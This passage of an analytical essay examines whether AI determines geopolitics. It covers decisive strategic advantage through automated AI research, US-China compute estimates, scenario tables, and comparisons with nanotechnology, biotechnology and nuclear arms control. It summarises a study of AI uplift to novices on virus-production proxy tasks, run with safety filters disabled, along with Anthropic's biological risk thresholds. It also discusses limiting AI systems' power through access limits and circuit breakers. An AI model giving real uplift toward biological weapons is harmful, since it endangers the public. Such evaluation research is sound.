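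The country that invents a military technology may not be the one that uses it best, as the history of the aircraft carrier shows. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was committed to battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as bases for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks the strongest military power runs the greatest risk of repeating Britain's mistake, because its officers have the least reason to change what they do.

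How long a first mover in military AI keeps its advantage depends on how fast rivals can copy the technology. Horowitz described two possibilities. If the most useful military AI is close to commercial AI, companies in many countries will develop it, leads will be short, and the gap between strong and weak militaries could narrow. Armies with equally good systems might then compete on numbers, for instance with swarms of cheap drones. If the most useful military AI has no civilian equivalent, as with software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will struggle to copy it and the first mover could have a lasting lead.

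Ding and Dafoe argue that a commercial technology does not make power more equal between states. They think downloading a model will not transform an army, just as buying one dynamo did not electrify one. Horowitz had listed one reason why power might not become more equal, which is that the cost of computing power could exclude all but the richest companies and countries.

The situation in 2026 combines parts of both possibilities. Private companies build frontier models mainly for commercial customers, but only a few countries produce them because training is so expensive. Horowitz's argument is also limited to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task. That limit matters more now than it did in 2018, because a frontier model can write software, analyse intelligence and help with research.

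### Whether a small lead could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals. The best-known argument that AI could provide one is based on AI's ability to do AI research. According to Pruet and colleagues, the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* examine how rapid progress could give a country such an advantage even from a small initial lead.

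The faster AI progresses, the more a lead of a few months matters. Suppose two countries make the same progress, but one is always *T* months behind. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's systems are 2^(*T*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month doubling time, they are about 1.4 times as capable. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would make the leader's systems 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, because there is no agreed unit for capability.

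The state with the best AI would then have to turn it into power over other states. Pruet and colleagues give the example of nuclear missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 the field would have made progress that would take a century at the old rate. The newest American missile submarines could then become easy to find long before the navy plans to retire them.

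Military planning could also produce a sudden advantage. A general might move supplies in a way that invites an attack, setting a trap that an opponent can recognise only by thinking several moves ahead. If only one side's AI can plan that far, a small difference in planning ability decides who falls into the trap. Pruet and colleagues contrast such jumps with gradual gains that grow as countries spend more on AI. A country that expects a jump has more reason to attack a leading rival early.

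One reply is that production takes time. A better design for a sensor or missile has no military effect until someone builds it in quantity, and data centres are also slow to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found that buildings at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to near-full operation. This reply is weaker for the kind of cyberattacks that Mythos made possible, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

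Espionage is another obstacle. Soviet spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly after four years. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy, and theft of the leader's weights would reduce *T* almost to zero. Even during its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin.

Rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it, either by reading published research or by distillation, which means training a less capable model to imitate a more capable one. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) put three questions about AI's future at the centre of American strategy, and one of them is whether imitation is easy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

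A country that copies a model still needs the hardware to run it. Sullivan and Feldman point out that chips, infrastructure and skilled people may be much harder to reproduce than software. If AI does the research, a country that steals the best model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it, so its research may fall behind again. Espionage and imitation therefore refute the argument for a decisive lead only if the follower also has enough computing power. Horowitz instead doubted the argument because he expected that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event and that others would catch up before the leader could consolidate its gains.

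### The United States and China in 2026

The research group Epoch AI publishes most of the available estimates of AI computing power. It usually gives them in H100 equivalents, which are multiples of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, though they were not statistically significant. Such growth favours countries that can afford to keep buying, which fits the first account, in which the leaders pull ahead. The slowdown since 2023 gives some support to the view that production will limit how far any leader can get.

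The capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power has grown 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If agents come to do most AI research, growth in agent capacity may matter more to the argument about a decisive lead.

The United States is far ahead of China on every measure of hardware in the table. The national shares are Epoch AI estimates reported in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is calculated from Epoch AI's finding that Horinger has 7% of that capacity.

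| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power, 2025 | About 15% | About 70% |
| Output of the main chip designer in 2026, in H100 equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | Nvidia: 23 million |
| Capacity of one large site in autumn 2026, in H100 equivalents | Horinger: 81,000 | Colossus 2: about 1.2 million |

Horinger has about the same capacity as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then. By this measure Horinger is two years behind, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

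These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Epoch AI relies partly on satellite images of moving cooling-tower fans and parked cars to judge whether a building at Horinger is operating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

Huawei is held back mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need and Chinese factories cannot yet make in large quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's because each chip is much weaker. With Chinese-made memory alone, that share could stay near 1% through 2028. Smuggling would help, but even with ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, Huawei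 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's total.

Huawei partly compensates by linking 384 chips into one high-speed system, against 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. The United States also has suppliers besides Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped two million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

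The gap in hardware supports the first account and the view that a leader could keep its lead, but the evidence on models points the other way. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less. China, with 15% of the world's computing power, has therefore produced models much closer to the frontier than its hardware would suggest.

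Analysts disagree about how Chinese developers stayed so close. Sullivan and Feldman describe two camps. One is sure that China means to beat the United States at the frontier. The other thinks China concentrates on using existing technology and tries to distil American breakthroughs once they appear. If distillation explains most of the progress, imitation is easy, as the second view requires, but China may still depend on American companies to make the breakthroughs first, because a developer who trains a model only to imitate a better one has no obvious way to overtake it. If Chinese researchers made most of the progress themselves, the gap in computing power matters less than it appears to.

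The falling price of AI also helps it spread to more states. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on that level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years if prices fell tenfold a year, and about $96 if they fell 3.23-fold a year. Almost any government can therefore afford last year's best capabilities, though the newest ones remain expensive.

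In 2026, AI models spread quickly, but the means to train and run them do not. Which matters more depends on how much a state gains from being a year ahead or from running many more copies of the same model.

### How the answer depends on speed, imitation and China's aims

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. In the table, "limited AI" means AI that becomes very useful but uneven, and then stops improving for a long time.

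| | China races for the frontier | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Something between an arms race and a space race; the winner could keep its lead | The United States stands alone at the frontier |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Superintelligence proliferates, and resilience matters most | The United States leads alone, but briefly |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long innovation race with lower stakes | The United States has a comfortable lead |
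| Limited AI, easy to copy | A race to spread AI systems through the world | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G |

The same table can be used to test whether AI is a determinant of geopolitics. Moving down a column changes the technology and keeps China's aims fixed, while moving across a row does the reverse. In the first column, the likely result changes from a possibly permanent lead to a contest over exports. If the essay is right about those worlds, the technology is a determinant. But China's aims also matter in every row, and most of all in the first, where they decide whether there is an arms race at all. According to the essay, this difference might not last, because China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

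Inventing a technology first matters most in the top row of the table, and diffusion matters most in the bottom row. Someone who expects AI to level off can therefore agree with Ding and still accept that a decisive lead is possible under other conditions. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal similarly writes that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect larger models and more computing power to keep improving AI, and that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics.

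The answers to the three questions may also change. The United States can make imitation harder, for instance by restricting chip exports. Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether imitation is easy, because the answer differs between models and hardware. The table also includes only one rival to the United States, as its creators acknowledge. In all eight worlds, other countries appear mainly as partners, customers or sources of risk.

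### Whether a middle power could leap ahead

Several writers expect AI to widen the existing gap between strong and weak states. A RAND commentary saw little chance of smaller states joining the leading powers. RAND also cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will raise productivity up to 9.4 times as much in China as in Latin America. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat argues that to be sovereign, a country must be able to design, train, run and protect its own advanced AI systems as well as use them, and that power over such systems is concentrating in the United States and China.

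Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* reports that middle powers and technology companies have a different hope, that AI will lead to a world with many centres of power. This hope has some basis. Horowitz noted that rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, have the most to gain from replacing soldiers with machines. Cheap open-weight models let them do this without training a frontier model. A middle power could become much stronger relative to its neighbours while its gap with the United States and China stays the same or grows.

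A larger leap may be possible, but history suggests it would take a long time. Japan could not keep Perry's steamships away in 1853, but in 1905 it defeated Russia with ships and methods largely acquired from abroad, which fits the diffusion account. The leap took half a century and a reorganisation of the whole state. If AI research speeds up as the argument for a decisive lead assumes, a middle power may not have that long. Pruet and colleagues warn that if important capabilities need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other states could become militarily irrelevant.

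Some middle powers already have leverage because they make parts that the leading AI powers need. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, cited by Epoch AI, found processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia's chips also depend on TSMC. Taiwan and South Korea can therefore affect how fast the United States and China build AI, although neither has a comparable frontier AI industry. This leverage lasts only while the leading powers cannot make the parts themselves, and China is already expanding its own memory production.

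## AI compared with biotechnology and nanotechnology

Biotechnology is the use and alteration of living things to make products, such as insulin from modified bacteria. Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, at least 500 times thinner than a human hair. Since the 1980s, writers who warned about AI have often warned about these two technologies too. They also predicted how power between states would change, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

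### Why writers group the three technologies

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described an "assembler", a molecular machine that would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. It could also copy itself. In Drexler's example, an assembler that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler expected assemblers to make goods very cheap, but feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days.

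Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned a wide audience about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy argued that the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium and closely guarded information, but Joy expected small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies without large facilities, because these depended more on knowledge than on rare materials. Companies were also developing them for profit, so governments could not keep them inside military laboratories.

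According to *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005), Drexler thought that the first state to build assemblers could quickly produce advanced weapons in large numbers or wage a kind of germ warfare. It could also use advanced AI to design weapons and plan strategy, and power would then be concentrated in that state. Joy feared instead that extreme individuals would gain destructive power that only states had held. He also thought that states might race to develop these technologies, and called such a race perhaps the greatest risk because it would be very hard to stop.

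The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in a 1997 paper that if assemblers were feasible, the world would eventually need an integrated system of international security. He wrote that governments relying only on their own "peace through strength" were on course for the next world war. The paper is in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded.

People disagree about AI in the same way. Those who expect a decisive strategic advantage from AI agree with Drexler that the leader gains most. Bremmer and Suleyman, who stressed how cheaply anyone can copy a trained model, are closer to Joy.

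### What came of the nanotechnology forecasts

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in late 2000. By 2003, governments in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the rest of the world were each spending $700–800 million a year on the field. Between a quarter and a third of the American government's money went to military research. Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, estimated that the United States spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as all other countries combined.

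Altmann estimated when various military uses of nanotechnology might arrive. Within five to ten years, armies might have battlefield sensors smaller than a millimetre, guns without metal parts and anti-personnel missiles a few millimetres long. Tiny armed robots, and rats or insects steered through implants, might take up to twenty years. Altmann saw motives for an arms race in almost all of these uses, even between allies, since the less advanced ones would feel pressure to keep up with the United States.

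Altmann argues most carefully about crises. A state could send very small robots into a rival's command centres before any fighting began. If the rival found some, it could hardly tell whether they were meant to spy or to attack, and it might have very little time to decide. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first. In a lecture, Altmann said that assemblers would be much more dangerous, mainly because states would race to automate arms production and feel pressure to attack pre-emptively.

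Altmann (2006) also argued the case for alarm in his book *Military nanotechnology*. A reviewer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wrote that the technology "could trigger a new arms race", according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

By 2017 about a third of the forecast dates for nanotechnology had proved roughly right, and the others had slipped by five to ten years. Most of the work was still at the research stage, and the military share of the American nanotechnology programme had fallen to about 10%. Joy had thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely" by about 2020, but nobody has built one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that self-copying mechanical robots at the nanoscale were impossible. Altmann replied that no obvious law of nature ruled them out. That remains true, but it gives governments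 little reason to plan for them.

Joy was an expert in computing and was not hostile to technology. *The Invisible Future*, which contains a reply to the essay, calls Joy "clearly no Luddite" and points out that Albert Einstein and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer also warned about the technology of their day. Joy had doubted for years that nanotechnology would work soon. In 1999, after hearing from a physicist that electronic parts made from single molecules had become practical, Joy concluded that assemblers would probably follow, mistaking progress on one component for progress on the whole machine.

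Yet armed autonomous systems, which Altmann wanted to ban, have since developed, mainly through better software and cheap commercial electronics. States also compete hard over advanced computer chips, whose transistors are on Altmann's own list of nanoscale objects. Chip-making is probably the kind of nanotechnology that matters most to relations between states, and much of its present importance comes from AI.

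### Six features compared

The table compares the technologies as they stand in 2026.

| Feature | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Almost any work with information, including research | Mainly medicine, farming and some industry | Mainly materials and electronics | In degree |
| Ease of copying | Copies of a trained model are exact and almost free | Organisms reproduce, but practical skill does not | A rival needs its own factories | In degree |
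| Physical bottlenecks | Advanced chips and electricity | Laboratory work and testing | Precision manufacturing | In degree |
| Speed of improvement | Very fast, and AI helps to build better AI | Fast for reading genes, slower for using them | Slower than forecasters expected | In degree so far |
| Action without an operator | Agents choose their own steps towards a goal | Germs spread and evolve, but have no goal | Almost none, since nobody has built an assembler | In kind |
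| Ease of verifying limits | Large data centres are visible, copied software is not | Very hard, because permitted and forbidden work look alike | Hard for very small devices | In degree |

AI has the widest range of uses of the three, but nanotechnology would have had a wider one if molecular assemblers had worked, since they could have made almost any product. AI and nanotechnology may both be general-purpose technologies. Biotechnology affects fewer industries but can still be dangerous, because a single pathogen can disrupt every industry at once, as the COVID-19 pandemic did.

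People can send a genetic sequence electronically, just as they can send the weights of an AI model. But the recipient of a sequence still needs materials and manual skill to make an organism from it, while the recipient of a model needs only suitable hardware to run a copy that works as well as the original.

Joy's claim that knowledge would be enough to use a dangerous technology holds fairly well for running an open-weight AI model, but not for making a frontier model, which takes scarce chips. Joy also thought a program that copied itself could at worst disable a machine or a network. That underrates the danger now that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on networks.

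Like AI, biotechnology can advance very quickly. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. But AI models, unlike sequencing machines, help develop their own successors by writing software and running experiments for AI developers.

If AI could do all of this work, its progress would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and it would differ in kind from biotechnology. Developers say that AI cannot yet do this. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers and had not sped up the company's progress enough to cross an internal threshold. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own models, but it reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reached a consistent result when it tested Mythos 5.

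Once given a goal, an AI agent can choose the steps, notice a mistake and try something else without an operator. Neither biotechnology nor nanotechnology does this, and the difference holds whether or not agents ever act outside their instructions. A virus also needs no operator, but it cannot change its method in response to failure. It does spread, mutate and cross borders, which is one reason generals have often distrusted biological weapons.

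Joy offered the useful rule that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden activity is harder to tell from permitted activity. Biological weapons are the best test of that rule.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it did not create an inspectorate to check compliance.

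The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories became part of the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

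Two rivals with similar science thus made opposite choices, which suggests that leaders' aims mattered more than the technology. But the technology also gave the United States a reason for restraint. According to Joy, Americans realised that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create and that hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily. A country that already has nuclear weapons gains little by developing a weapon that others can copy cheaply.

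Joy called the American decision to give up biological weapons "a shining example of relinquishment" and hoped for something similar with the newer technologies. The Soviet programme weakens this example, since it continued despite American restraint and the treaty provided no way to detect the violation. Giving up AI would also sacrifice far more commercial value, because biological weapons had almost none.

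In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing, a set of methods for changing DNA at chosen points, among the threats from weapons of mass destruction. His office was concerned that it was cheap, widespread and developing fast. No known attack has used an edited organism since. That is mildly reassuring, but a state can hide a programme for many years without using it, as the Soviet Union did.

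Inspectors could verify limits on AI more easily than limits on biological technology, but less easily than limits on nuclear technology. A vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant can use the same equipment, and the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system. But the largest AI data centres are easy to find in satellite images, unlike a small biological laboratory. Inspectors could therefore monitor the training of frontier models more easily than the use of models that people have already copied.

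### Whether AI matters more because it speeds up the other two

Some people set AI apart from biotechnology and nanotechnology because it can do research. If AI designs organisms and materials faster than people can, any danger from the other two fields becomes partly an effect of AI, and the state that leads in AI may also lead in those fields.

AI has already changed biology. Determining a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict it from the protein's sequence. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs proteins that do not exist in nature. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had made working viruses, which infect only bacteria, using entire genomes generated by an AI model. The team tested about 300 designs,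 and 16 worked.

The researchers still had to build and test those 300 designs by hand. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a project's work by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If design is half of the work and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project runs about twice as fast. If AI can do 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project runs about 9 times as fast.

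AI could also reduce the laboratory work by choosing better experiments. If this made half of the experiments in the first example unnecessary, the project would run about four times as fast instead of twice as fast. The speedup therefore depends mostly on the work that AI does not do, and robots that ran experiments would change it more than a better design program would.

#### A trial with 153 novices

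Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people do laboratory work. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, they gave 153 people with little or no experience tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

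Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

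The models may have helped so little because they often recommended the wrong materials or genetic sequences, and novices could not easily spot the errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample. Participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and their confidence in its help fell during the trial.

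The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also novices, who did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models they used are now about a year and a half old.

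Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and often brought it close to or above that of human experts. There was no benefit on one benchmark, which asked for long answers about virology. Amdahl's law would predict the contrast between the two experiments if laboratory skill limits what novices can do.

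#### Anthropic's risk thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

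Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run, which are harder to repeat than automated ones. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because a capable model attracts customers but requires costly safeguards if it is dangerous.

The trial and the thresholds are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured how often ordinary beginners succeeded with older models, while Anthropic judges whether a newer model could help someone dangerous. The higher threshold matters more for relations between states. A great power can already hire thousands of biologists, as the Soviet Union did. A model that replaced rare experts would help smaller states most, because they lack such people. It could spread the ability to build new weapons without giving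 the leading AI power any advantage.

#### Three objections

The strongest objection to the idea that AI's effect on other fields sets it apart is that progress in those fields is still limited by slow laboratory work done by people. Evidence from 2025 supports this objection, but the objection may weaken as companies automate laboratories.

Another objection is that earlier technologies also sped up other fields. Electricity made cheap aluminium and X-ray machines possible, and computers made it practical to assemble the human genome. In 2000, Joy predicted that much faster computers would combine with advances in genetics and physics to release enormous power. Some forecasters expected nanotechnology to come first and produce AI, because assemblers would build far better computers. AI does differ from a faster computer if it also chooses the problem and interprets the result. But that difference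 comes from its ability to act by itself, and the fact that it speeds up other fields adds little to the argument.

The failed predictions about nanotechnology are a reason for caution about forecasts in general. Serious people predicted an arms race over assemblers, machines that nobody knew how to build. Governments funded nanotechnology, but no such race followed. AI differs because much of the concern is about systems that already work, such as Mythos. Predictions about superintelligence are more like those about assemblers, since both concern a machine that does not yet exist and assume that it will improve or multiply without much human help. However, the evidence for superintelligence is better, because AI models have kept improving across many kinds of work, while assemblers never reached a first prototype.

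### Where the nuclear comparison helps and misleads

People compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with biotechnology or nanotechnology, at least when they discuss war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rivals, international agreements and the safety of nuclear power stations. These works rarely treat the two technologies as alike, and most use nuclear history as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals.

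The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its tight security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to give them time for it.

Calling the whole competition over AI an arms race is misleading. Scholars in Hatz's review tend to reject the label because most AI is not a weapon, though they accept that states may race to build military AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. No event has yet given governments a shared sense of AI's danger, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons in 1945.

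Advanced chips seem comparable to uranium because AI developers need them and few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. If a state loses control of a model's weights, anyone can copy them without limit, a problem with no close nuclear parallel. For these reasons, many scholars doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could do the same for AI. The researcher Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could manage the problem by focusing on chips and preparing their methods early.

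Hatz argues that the comparison is no less valuable for the differences, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of careful research, but not of a politician who invokes the Manhattan Project without further analysis. Hatz also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of their authors presumably already found the comparison worthwhile.

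The history of nuclear agreements is probably the most useful part for diplomats. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute this to timing, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, China could see a proposal to freeze AI development at its present level much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

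## Whether states and firms control AI

An agreement to freeze AI development would work only if governments could make developers keep to it. People who regard AI as a tool think that governments and companies do have AI under control, and they reject the determination thesis for that reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. People choose what AI systems to build and what to use them for.
2. The same people can withhold an AI system or stop it.
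3. If people could have withheld or stopped a technology, its effects are theirs.

If all three are true, AI is a tool, and the aims of governments and companies explain its effect on world politics. RAND's description of AI as layered on existing power suggests that most of these people already run powerful states and companies.

The first premise is hard to deny, since Anthropic chose to train Mythos and then to restrict it. The third premise needs some qualification because people often fail to foresee what a technology will do, though we normally hold drivers responsible for cars they could have stopped. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

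### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their definition of "normal" includes important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself helps determine its future.

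Part of their case is that AI spreads slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. People can intervene at each stage. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, partly because tools that do well in tests can fail in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after the doctor suspects an infection. Even when many people adopt AI, they may use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

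The rest of their case depends on the difference between capability, what a system can do, and power, its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and audit it before anyone relies on it.

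Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. They expect that the person would approve decisions without scrutiny, or that organizations requiring approval would lose out to less careful competitors. They thus accept that competition can remove a safeguard even when the people who use it would prefer to keep it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulators can usually deal with companies inside a country that compete by neglecting safety. American steamboat and meatpacking companies did this until regulation made them bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to neglect safety, because a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly harms itself. They point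 out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

This reasoning does not extend to weapons, which harm the other side, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their essay is therefore good evidence that a government can control how its hospitals and car makers use AI, but little evidence about rival armies.

#### Replies to critics

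Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can act at many points along it. In their view, most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore said that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. They told critics who asked about 2027 that it would look much like 2025.

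The economic half of that forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. But he thought its risks in cybersecurity and biology set it apart from normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had never applied their argument about jobs to misuse. They agreed that an attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. The risk then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

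Resilience may well be the best policy, but it protects a society from AI's harms without giving it control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience partly because they expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available whatever governments do, an expectation that is hard to reconcile with the second premise.

### Who benefits if AI seems unstoppable

Other critics think AI seems unstoppable mainly because powerful people describe it that way. Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of short essays on AI and war. One contributor, Elke Schwarz, observes that technology executives who speak of AI as an overwhelming force tend to obscure their own part in making it. By claiming to know the future, they also influence what governments fear and fund. Marijn Hoijtink finds a similar pattern in armed forces that treat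 Ukraine as a laboratory for new weapons. Because they count each failure as a lesson for the next experiment, no failure can give them a reason to stop experimenting.

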